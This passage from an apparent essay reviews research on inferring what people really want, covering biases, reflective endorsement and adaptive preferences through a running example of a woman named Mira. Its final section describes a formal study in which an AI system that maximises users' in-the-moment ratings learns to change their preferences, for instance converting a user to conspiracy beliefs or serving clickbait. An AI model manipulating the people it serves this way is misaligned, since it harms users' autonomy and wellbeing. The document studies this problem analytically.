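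The study also had twelve people play a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags, and most crashed it often. They seemed to play as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the system inferred that their actions suited a slower version of the game. When it used that inference to help them, they landed successfully more often. Their agreement with the statement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. However, the sample was small, and the system was given the players' landing target while inferring how they thought the game worked. The study used only simulated people to test whether the system could infer unknown wants.

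The help replaced a player's command with one that would move the craft where she expected to go, so she didn't have to learn anything about gravity. This is a sensible way to serve an informed preference in a game that needs split-second reactions. An assistant that treated Mira the same way would change her "decline" to "accept" because it had inferred that she had a false belief about the fee. But it has time to tell her the actual fee instead, and its inference might be wrong.

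Both methods can fail if the designer is wrong about which kind of mistake the person makes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She was too optimistic about how long the work would take. A system that looked only for impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and might delete her draft so that she could do it again.

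Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn people's mistakes from data. They used a neural network to represent how a person turns wants into actions, and tested it on twelve kinds of simulated people, including impatient, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. To score each method, they made the best plan they could for the wants it had inferred, then measured what share of the available reward that plan earned when judged by the simulated person's real wants.

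| What the system assumed about the person | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| She plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| She follows the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Her mistakes are unknown, but her goals in some tasks are known | 89.5% |
| Her mistakes and goals are unknown, but she is close to rational | 86.4% |
| Her mistakes and goals are unknown, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

A system that learned people's mistakes did better than one that assumed the wrong mistakes, but only when it had some known goals or started from the assumption that people are nearly rational. Without either, it learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted, yet it predicted their behaviour better than the version that started from near-rationality. For simulated people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4 percent of their moves in new mazes, compared with 63.6 percent for the other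 version. A company that judged Mira's assistant by how well it predicted her next click could therefore prefer the version that had learned the least about what she wants.

The neural network also introduced errors. When the simulated person planned perfectly and Shah and colleagues used an exact planner, they recovered 98.1 percent of the reward. With the learned planners, that fell to between 86 and 89 percent. They judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, though they expected better networks to reduce it. Their method also relied on people making the same kind of mistake across similar tasks, but Mira might put off forms for months and never be late to see a friend.

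Mistakes can also help a system learn what people value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several biases and found that a system that knew the bias could often learn more from them than from perfectly rational people. Mira's case shows why. If she were perfectly rational, she would refuse the course every time, whether it was worth 1 unit less to her than declining or 10 units less. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she would refuse 73 percent of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the frequency of her lapses indicates how much she cares.

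In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave drivers one of four sets of preferences, which differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic similarly whatever their preferences, so the system gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.386 units of information about those preferences. Drivers who planned three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which raised the gain to 0.696.

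These gains depended on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' system treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. But in many of their tests, a system that assumed people had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. All the people were simulated, but the finding suggests that an assistant could benefit from recognising that Mira procrastinates, even with a poor estimate of how badly.

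### People who are still finding out what they want

The studies above assume that a person's mistakes stay the same while the system watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It studies people who learn what they want by trying things, such as a viewer who samples several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The system sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

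What the system can learn depends on how she learns. Suppose she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average gap between what she gets and what her best option would have given her shrinks to zero over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the system can then find her best option by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward lost by following these guesses is at most one unit more than she loses while learning. They also prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of her preferences. For example, a viewer who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or enjoy all films equally, and the system can't infer which from her choices.

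A learner whose choices approach the Boltzmann model reveals more, because she keeps choosing her lesser options at rates that reflect how much she likes them. The system can estimate her utilities from how often she picks each option. The average error of these estimates shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough, β is known, and the utilities are given a common zero point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture similar guarantees for two other measures of error, but have not proved them.

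The proofs assume that a person's estimates approach the truth, and Mira's may not. A viewer learns about thrillers by watching one, but someone who declines a course because of an imaginary fee never sees a bill showing that it is free. Even if Mira learns the truth, the frequency method adjusts slowly. Suppose she declines 90 of her first 100 offers, then hears that the course is free and starts accepting 69 in every 100. After 200 offers she has accepted 79, and the method's estimate for the course is still 0.4 units below declining. After 1,100 offers the estimate is about +0.6. An assistant that knew when she had learned the price could ignore the old refusals and get close to +0.8 much sooner.

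Economists have worked on the same problem for longer, and Rawat and Rust's 2026 review of dynamic discrete choice describes how economists usually handle beliefs. They commonly assume "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the real probabilities. An economist can then measure those probabilities directly and use people's choices to estimate what they want. But this assumption rules out the possibility that Mira is misinformed. Her record yields a single number, the 2.2-unit gap, so an economist who assumes her beliefs are true must attribute the whole gap to her wants.

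An observer can also do the reverse and infer unknown beliefs from known wants. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed each server wants to win the game. By also restricting the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could use the direction of the serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances. This is convincing because hardly anyone doubts that a professional wants to win. An assistant has no equally safe assumption about what Mira wants. If it assumed that everyone wants better-paid work, it would attribute every refusal to a false belief, even when the person was content with their current job.

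Rawat and Rust also point out that reward functions that fit a person's past behaviour can disagree about what she would do if her actions had different consequences. Working out Mira's informed preference requires this kind of prediction, because we need to know what she would choose if she expected different consequences from enrolling. Some of these predictions are the same whichever reward function is right, and that may be true if we correct only her belief about a simple price. The prediction is much less reliable if we correct many beliefs at once, about her abilities, her prospects and how her family would react.

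### Discarding choices made in error

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to correct for mistakes without estimating anyone's utilities. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they describe each choice by the options available and the conditions in which the person chose, such as the time of day or how the options were presented. One option counts as better for the person than another if the person never picks the other when both are available. Before applying this test, an economist may discard choices made in conditions known to produce error. In one of their examples, an American visitor to Britain looks left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right, so his choice to step out isn't evidence that he wants to be hit by a car.

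The test gives no ranking when applied to Mira's whole record, because she has sometimes declined the course and sometimes accepted it. If she believed in the fee throughout, the economist should discard all these choices and wait for her to choose again knowing the right price. The economist could already get the +0.8 from joint inference, but only by guessing what she believed and how much the fee mattered to her. Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids that guess, but as a result it often gives no ranking. Even if Mira had been informed and accepted 69 percent of the time, the method would not rank her options unless something about the other 31 percent of her choices justified discarding them.

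Someone has to decide which conditions justify discarding a choice. Bernheim and Rangel wanted evidence from psychology or neuroscience about the process of choosing, showing that the person had failed to notice, remember or correctly foresee something relevant. An analyst's dislike of the choice would not be enough. This test works well for the visitor at the kerb, but less well for tiredness, money worries, advertising or low mood, which affect judgement by degrees and are present in many ordinary decisions. A clinician might say that hopelessness distorts people's forecasts and discard every refusal Mira made while she felt hopeless. Her lowered aspirations would then count as an error after all, although no particular belief of hers had turned out to be false.

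Whoever runs the assistant could also apply the rule only to choices that go one way. If a training agency discards refusals made by tired people, it should also discard their acceptances, and any acceptance that followed an exaggerated claim about salaries. An assistant supplied by Mira's employer might look for mistakes only among the days when she said yes.

Mira has a better claim than either of them to choose the conditions. She might ask the assistant to ignore anything she decides after midnight but to take her seriously when she is gloomy, because she thinks she is most honest with herself then. She can't name a false belief she doesn't know she has, but she can ask the assistant to check the price of anything she turns down.

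## The view that the target is what a person would endorse on reflection

Suppose Mira knows that the course is free, judges her chance of passing correctly, and makes no error about how to get what she wants. She still declines, and the value of the course to her stays at −2.2 units. Later she thinks it over carefully and realizes that she is declining because she dreads looking stupid in a classroom, as she has since school. She would rather not be someone who makes decisions out of that dread.

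On the reflective view, a preference counts fully only if its holder would stand by it after careful thought. True beliefs and good reasoning about means are not enough, since someone can be well informed about what they desire and still wish they didn't desire it. An assistant that only corrected mistakes would therefore leave Mira's preference alone, while one that followed the reflective view would have something to correct. The view's main attraction is that the standard is Mira's own, so a system can discount some of a person's ends without a designer's theory of which ends are good.

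### Second-order desires, therapy and advice

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* supplied the vocabulary for this view. It compares two drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and he wants to act on the second desire. The willing addict is glad to have his craving. They make the same purchases, so a system that observed only their choices would treat them alike, although only the willing addict endorses what he does. Frankfurt wanted to explain free will and what makes someone a person, not what is good for people, but his distinction fits Mira's dread well.

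Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, which leaves unexplained why it should be decisive. Mira may have picked up her wish to be braver from a motivational video, and asking whether she endorses that wish only raises the same question about her endorsement. Frankfurt later answered that the series of higher-order desires ends when a person commits herself wholeheartedly and sees no reason to question the matter further. That fairly describes one way reflection stops, but people also stop because they are tired.

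Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), relied on a psychological process instead of levels of desire. He called the process cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts and logic to mind at the times when they bear on her desire, while nobody praises, blames or persuades her. Brandt called a desire irrational if it would fade under this treatment. Mira may know that nobody in an evening class will laugh at her and still feel the dread. Brandt thought repeated exposure to the fact could wear such dread away, much as a therapist treats a phobia. He also thought desires inflated by early deprivation might fade.

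His test depends on whether a desire would change, regardless of whether there is any reason for it to. If Mira's dread were so deep that no exposure could shift it, the dread would pass the test. Vividness can also change a desire for the worse. For example, a patient who pictured every cut of a necessary operation might lose the will to have it.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) treats the improved self as an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the adviser would want for the person in his actual situation, which can differ from what the adviser would want for himself. A version of Mira who already knew everything would have no use for a training course, but she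 could still want the actual Mira to take it.

### Extrapolating a person or assembling her preferences

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea into AI safety with *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed. He also named three ways an extrapolation can be untrustworthy. *Spread* means that it could produce many different results, *muddle* means that the wishes contradict each other, and *distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The proposal specifies a goal but does not say how to compute it.

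Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to describe the computation in more detail in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He starts from *partial preferences*, judgements that people make inside small mental models. Someone planning a trip to the cinema imagines going with a friend and going without, and prefers going with the friend. The model leaves out everything else, so the judgement is genuine but narrow. A system would collect many such judgements, estimate how strongly the person holds each, and combine them into one utility function. By default it adds up preferences about the world. It combines preferences about one's own identity, which Armstrong thinks are more fragile, in a way that avoids sacrificing too much of any one. The person's meta-preferences, such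 as a wish to be more generous, can then change the weights or even the method.

A simplified version for Mira might contain three partial preferences about the course. The better pay is worth +3 to her, the dread of the classroom −4, and the loss of evenings with friends −1.2. They add up to the familiar −2.2. Now let w be the share of its original weight that the dread keeps once the system has taken account of her wish not to be ruled by it:

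value of the course = 3 − 4w − 1.2

The course is still slightly worse than declining at w = 0.5 (−0.2), but better at w = 0.25 (+0.8). The sign changes at w = 0.45, so the system has to estimate whether Mira disowns the dread and how strongly. A passing wish to be braver shouldn't cancel a fear that has shaped her life for twenty years.

Armstrong distrusts the goal of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person revises her preferences and meta-preferences until they all agree. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he points out that very simple preferences reach this state easily, and that someone who cares about nothing is already in it. A process that checks only for consistency could also change a person's preferences greatly before it stops. He wants the result to be consistent but still close to her starting preferences, even though she must give up some of them because they rest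 on false beliefs.

Tan and colleagues doubt that the end product should be a single utility function. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that some of those values may have no common measure, and that a rational agent need not rank every pair of options. Armstrong replies in effect that a utility function can be as complicated as anyone likes, and that without one a person's preferences drift with chance events. He seems right about what utility functions can represent. But if Mira has no settled rate of exchange between pay and friendship, a system that fills in the numbers imposes one on her.

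### One stream of clicks from two selves

Online platforms face the same problem, because they can observe what people watch but not what they would endorse watching. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled a platform whose owners sincerely want to make users happy and take longer visits as a sign of success. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

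The user in the model has two selves. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if it does, the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. Time on the platform costs W per item, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and is worth v − W per item. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives

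expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this. If the expected value is negative, the user stays away.

Take W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and let the platform make its content gradually harder to put down:

| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Average length of visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 5 |
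| 0.5 | 11 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 items | 0 |
| Above 0.83 | No visit | 0 |

The platform sees steady improvement until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that, when only p changes, the content that maximises the length of visits gives the user no net value. Visits get longer as p rises for as long as she visits at all, so their length peaks exactly where a visit stops being worth her while. The platform can't tell from session length alone that she is close to quitting, because visits would also average 14 items if p stayed at zero and the content held her real interest for longer, and then their value would be 7 instead of 1.

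Pull is not always bad, because content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.4p in the same example, the user does best at p = 0.5, where a visit is worth 6 to her. A platform that maximises visit length raises p to about 0.9, where visits average between 18 and 19 items and are worth nothing to her.

All of this assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues state explicitly that they adopt that perspective, and the mathematics would work equally well for someone who treated the impulsive self's preferences as the real ones. The model does show that if people have a reflective self worth serving, good intentions and more data on clicks are not enough to serve it.

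### What people say when someone asks them

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from, and said for each whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

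Participants rated the engagement ranking's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the alternative's, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking kept people on the site for longer. If clicks tracked what people say they want, the difference should have been large. Participants rated the engagement ranking's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). These effects are small to moderate, and what people clicked on differed most clearly from what they said they wanted when the tweets were political.

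Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and people saw about as much hostility towards their opponents as in the engagement feed. Asking people what they want may therefore have made their feeds more one-sided. However, each person's ten tweets came from a pool of only about twenty, half of them already picked for engagement. A larger pool might contain civil tweets by opponents that people would gladly read.

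A quick yes or no to twenty tweets also falls short of careful thought. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck came closer with an experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They showed 110 people, mostly students, six basic rules of rational choice. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. Participants could let a rule determine their choices, with real money at stake, and about 85 percent accepted each one. Participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and a choice they had made, and could change either, both or neither.

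People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of the 468 conflicts, gave up the rule in 13 percent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent. To check that people weren't just being obliging, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the reverse of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the transitivity case. Only about a tenth of people accepted these reversed rules, and when those people broke one, they more often dropped the rule than changed their choice. This is decent evidence that people will call some of their choices mistakes once they see what those choices imply.

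The evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. An online follow-up with 500 people tested one of the harder rules, *independence*, which says that mixing the same third lottery into two options shouldn't change which one you choose. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its reverse in 31 percent too. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data rule by rule in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They found that people changed their choices to fit the rule more often than its reverse for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change your choice. They confirmed the second result with 451 new participants, though the effect was smaller. The data are thin for some of the other four rules, and people had broken the reverse of one of them only seven times, which leaves little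 to compare with.

People may also leave a conflict unresolved without endorsing their choice. The most popular rule was to take a lottery if it gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount. It is hard to see why anyone would want to break this rule, yet people left 49 percent of their conflicts with it in place. Bayle and colleagues suspect that they didn't understand how the rule applied. Fatigue may also have played a part, because in a version where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, people left 33 percent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 percent of their last. If Mira reviews her refusals and changes nothing, she may have endorsed them, or she may have been tired.

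### Asking for values instead of verdicts

Chatbots are usually trained on people's comparisons of outputs, which record what people prefer but not why. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to collect the reasons in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). A language model interviews someone about how an AI should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks follow-up questions to get beyond slogans and learn what the person would pay attention to in choosing well, then writes the answer on a card. Other participants read short stories about someone who moves from one card's value to another's in that situation, and say whether she became wiser. Their answers form a network of arrows between values, which the researchers call a *moral graph*. A model trained on it would favour the values that the arrows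 lead to.

In a trial with 500 Americans, 89.1 percent felt that the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought the resulting graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. These figures are high for such divisive questions, but they measure satisfaction with the procedure, and a story written by a language model can make almost any change of mind sound like growth. The study elicited and reconciled values but did not train a model on the result.

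Two papers from 2025 study methods closer to AI training. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law had a language model lead people through a dialogue in which they criticised an AI agent's behaviour and worked out what they thought of it. A second model used the dialogue to predict how each person would judge new behaviour. In studies with 30 participants, its predictions were 9 to 12 percent more accurate than those of a version without the reflection. This shows that reflective dialogue makes people's judgements easier to predict, but it can't show that the judgements improved, because the studies measured accuracy against those same judgements.

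In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues trained language models on feedback from evaluators who first saw a simulation of what would happen if the user took the model's advice. One setting was advice about online courses. These models served users better than models trained on immediate reactions, which had learned to make options sound good. Someone rating advice to Mira would see how her first month might go before judging whether the advice had helped her. Most of that improvement probably supports the previous view, since it comes from better forecasts of consequences, and Mira couldn't work out what to make of her dread from forecasts alone. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model trained on people's considered judgements about their own motives serves them better over months or years.

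### Reflection can end in different places

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people accepted a rule in the abstract before they saw the choices that broke it. As *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) explains, a rival approach by Humphrey and Kruse confronts people directly. Bayle and colleagues report that, under this approach, people kept violating the independence rule even after hearing the arguments for it. This raises the possibility that people who commit to a principle first will change their choices to fit it, while people who choose first will defend their choices. The experiments don't prove this, because they differ in more than the order of events.

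An invented example shows how that could happen to Mira. She starts out valuing the course at −2.2. Talking to a former student would raise that value by 4, but only if it hasn't already dropped below −3, the point at which she writes the course off. Going through her household budget for the months of study would lower it by 1. If she talks to the student first, the value rises to +1.8, then falls to +0.8, and she accepts. If she does the budget first, the value falls to −3.2, and talking to the student doesn't change it. In both cases she has considered the same facts and stands by her conclusion.

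One reply, suggested by Yudkowsky's notion of spread, is to act only on conclusions that most routes reach. Ten considerations can be taken in more than 3.6 million orders, though a system could sample them. Mira's answer depends on the route, so the system should not treat either answer as hers.

Armstrong acknowledges in the Future of Life Institute interview that people can learn different preferences from the same information if they receive it in a different order. He would openly choose one reasonable method and keep the result close to the starting point. But preferring the closer result is not neutral. The Mira who refuses has moved 1 unit from where she began and the Mira who accepts has moved 3, so this rule favours refusal, and it would usually favour whatever people already do.

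The person could instead choose the order herself. Mira might say that she wants to hear from the student first because she knows that budgets always frighten her. That choice may itself have depended on the order in which she considered something else, but in practice it seems a good place to stop, since otherwise the assistant would choose the order and therefore the answer. Order-dependence is a serious objection to the idea that reflection uncovers a fact about Mira that already existed, but a much weaker one to the idea that she is entitled to make up her mind.

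### An adviser too unlike the person

Railton's adviser needs to know what each possible life would be like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that nobody could know this in the way required. Part of what it is like to live in a small traditional community is never having known anything else, and an adviser who remembers many other lives can't have that experience. If she lives the lives one after another, each affects how she experiences the next, and order matters again. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, we can't predict how her mind would respond to something so strange. Sobel also pointed out that the adviser might see an ordinary human life as we see a life with severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

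Connie Rosati made a related point in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People see the value in a life partly because of their own temperament and limits. Someone able to appreciate every life from the inside would have no particular character left, and it is unclear why Mira should care what that person recommends, even if we call her "Mira-Plus".

These objections are strong against an adviser who knows everything, but Mira doesn't need one. She is comparing two lives that both start from her present one, and someone who had spent a month on the course would know most of what matters. Rosati herself suggested a repair in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). Under it, improved conditions for judging count only if the person, thinking about them in her ordinary state, would accept them as the right ones. Mira might well trust her own judgment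 after a trial week or a good night's sleep, but refuse to be governed by a being who remembers a thousand lives. However, an adviser who knows less can miss things. If Mira would never think to consult anyone who had left her town, the repaired theory may leave out what such a person could tell her.

### What reflection might change for Mira

Reflection would probably help Mira most if she is procrastinating. If she considers both her plan to enrol and her reluctance on the day, and sides with the plan, the assistant has a reason to do the same that doesn't come from its designer. It can then remind her, or hold her to a deadline she sets. The case where she dreads classrooms is similar, though disowning a fear doesn't make it go away. If she enrolled, she would still feel it in class, so a considerate assistant would look for a small or online class before treating the fear as noise.

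If she is content with her life, thinking about it for an hour may only make her more sure of that. If she decides that her evenings with friends are worth more than the pay, the assistant should stop raising the subject. It should also be careful how it invites her to reflect, because a leading question can create the preference it was meant to reveal.

Lowered hopes are the hardest case, because Mira has to reflect using standards she learned in the same place as her expectations. She may ask herself whether she wants more and answer, calmly and consistently, that people like her are better off not wanting things. That preference would pass Frankfurt's test. It might fail Brandt's, if years of scarcity had produced it and repeated exposure to the facts would remove it, but nobody could tell by asking her this evening.

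## The view that preferences should be judged by how they were formed

If hardship shaped both Mira's expectations and how she judges them, asking her to reflect may only produce the same answer again. An alternative is to examine how her preference was formed. On this view, a preference loses some or all of its authority if the wrong kind of process produced it, even if the person is well informed, reasons well and stands by it. Since every preference is produced by some process, it is difficult to say which ones are the wrong kind.

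### The fox and the monk

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, gave the view its modern form in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox and the grapes. The book criticizes utilitarianism, which judges arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, a utilitarian sees no loss to him in being denied them. Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should determine what is just when a shortage may have shaped those wants.

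Elster objected to a particular way that preferences change. Wanting something out of reach is uncomfortable, and a person can relieve the discomfort by losing the want, without intending to or noticing. He contrasted this with *character planning*, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what is possible, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. A monk who gives up his property and practises until he no longer misses it may end up with wants as modest as the fox's, but he chose the change and can explain it.

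Elster also thought that unnoticed adaptation usually makes people devalue what they can't have, while character planning makes them value what they do have more highly. Adapted preferences tend to reverse when the options improve, whereas a preference learned by trying both options should persist. This suggests making the rejected option available and seeing whether the person still refuses it. The course is already open to Mira and free, so her continued refusals are weak evidence against sour grapes, but only if she has understood that the offer is meant for people like her.

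Elster also warned against assuming that whoever benefits from people's resignation to their situation must have caused it. Mira's employer gains if she stays unqualified, but he may not have caused her to give up hope.

### Two tests for a bad history

Elster admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of an autonomous preference, one that is properly the person's own. Ben Colburn tried to fill this gap in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011). He argued that adaptation undermines autonomy because it depends on *covert influence*, which works only if the person is unaware of it. The fox can't go on finding the grapes sour because they are out of reach once he recognizes that this is the reason, whereas the monk can train himself to want less while knowing that he is doing so. Not knowing the cause of a preference doesn't by itself make the influence covert. A woman may not know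 that she likes jazz because her father played it, but she could find out and like it just as much.

John Christman tests a desire by how the person responds, or would respond, to the way it formed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he held that a desire is autonomous only if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her judgement must also be free of self-deception and of influences that disable reflection. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he put the test in terms of alienation. A desire fails if she would repudiate it and feel it as a constraint after reflecting on how she came to have it. Simple reflective endorsement requires less, because someone can endorse a preference without knowing its history.

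The monk passes both tests. But suppose he entered the monastery after a woman turned him down, and told himself that he had never cared about marriage. Thirty years later he sees what he was doing, laughs about it and has no wish to leave. His preference passes Christman's test. It failed Colburn's test when it formed, but Colburn could say that the old influence no longer sustains it, since the monk now understands that influence and stays anyway. That seems right, and it means that the relevant history includes what sustains a preference as well as what started it.

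A person raised to be servile is a harder case for these tests. Thomas Hill's *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973) describes a wife who always puts her husband's wishes before her own and is glad to. Suppose her parents taught her this openly and gave her their reasons. Their influence doesn't need to stay hidden, so it passes Colburn's test. She also knows her history and is grateful for it, so she could fail only Christman's requirement that nothing has disabled her reflection. If that requirement concerns her ability to imagine other lives and weigh reasons, she may meet it easily. If she fails it because she doesn't see that she matters as much as her husband does, then the test contains a moral standard unrelated to history. Christman resists that second reading and accepts that an autonomous person can choose a subservient life. Serene Khader, a philosopher who rejects autonomy-based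 tests of adaptive preference, starts from a standard of well-being instead.

In Mira's case, the two tests give the same result for manipulation. If her employer keeps remarking that people who take the course never find steady work, and she learns why he says it, the remarks will probably stop working and she will probably be furious. The tests can give different results for resignation. It fails Colburn's test because it works only while she doesn't see it. But if someone tells Mira that she stopped wanting courses because she never had the chance to take one, she may answer that any sensible person would have done the same. Christman would then have to respect her refusal.

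Both tests give the assistant a reason to tell her what it suspects. Knowing about a covert influence weakens it, and she can't reject a history she doesn't know. However, the assistant might be wrong about her past, and a persuasive false story about how she came to want so little would itself be manipulation.

### When the machine changes what it measures

The assistant may itself become part of the history of Mira's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this situation. The standard model of reinforcement learning has states of the world, actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one fixed reward function. They added a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything about her that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.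 The system's actions can change it:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to condition θ′, given their present states and the system's action a. Each condition has its own reward function R_θ, which assigns a value to every possible step. The model can therefore represent what a person now thinks of something that would happen to her after she had changed.

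In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he naturally is rates a step of nothing at 10 and a step of conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at 100 and a step of nothing at −100. If the system stops, he goes back to how he was. Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the rating:

| Whose ratings count | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories every time |
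|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

If a system that maximises the sum of his ratings at each step influences him, it incurs one loss of 100 and then gets 100 at every later step. Over two steps, influencing him gives a total of 0 and leaving him alone gives 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three or more steps, influencing him gives the higher total, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

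Planning over a shorter period does not reliably help. It removes the kinds of influence that take time to produce results, but clickbait works immediately and loses the user's trust only later. A system that plans over a short period therefore chooses clickbait, even when one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise when preferences can change:

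| Definition | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person rates it at the time | Favours turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | Everything, as she rates it at the end | Ignores what she thought beforehand, so a lasting conversion counts as a success |
| Initial reward | Everything, as she would have rated it at the start | Can lock in her first preferences, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
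| Natural shifts reward | Everything, as she would have rated it had the system done nothing | Gives up on helping her preferences develop better than they would have alone, and still allows some unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only from behaviour that leaves her preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
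| Privileged reward | Everything, as rated by the preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose those preferences |
| ParetoUD | Behaviour that every version of her rates at least as highly as inaction, with no improvement available that costs no version anything | Often permits nothing except inaction |

In their analysis, systems that recommend content to maximise clicks come closest to the first definition. The usual training of chatbots on human feedback comes closest to the second, because people judge an answer after it may already have influenced them. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

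The third definition is not always safe. A system that serves Bob's original preferences has no reason to change them, so if Bob is already a believer when the system first learns what he wants, it will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and it keeps encouraging him after he finds that he hates it.

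Carroll and colleagues propose the last definition themselves, but it fails because it is too cautious. Bob's natural self gives inaction the highest possible score, so any action makes that version of him worse off. They conclude that all eight definitions either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be much use. The conclusion is stronger because they assume that the system already knows every version of the person and how its actions would change the person, which a real system would have to learn.

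Their most telling example is mathematically identical to Bob's case but has a different story. Diana is on the sofa, scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has started. Many people would side with the energetic Diana and with the natural Bob, but a formula that used only the mathematical structure would have to treat the two cases alike.

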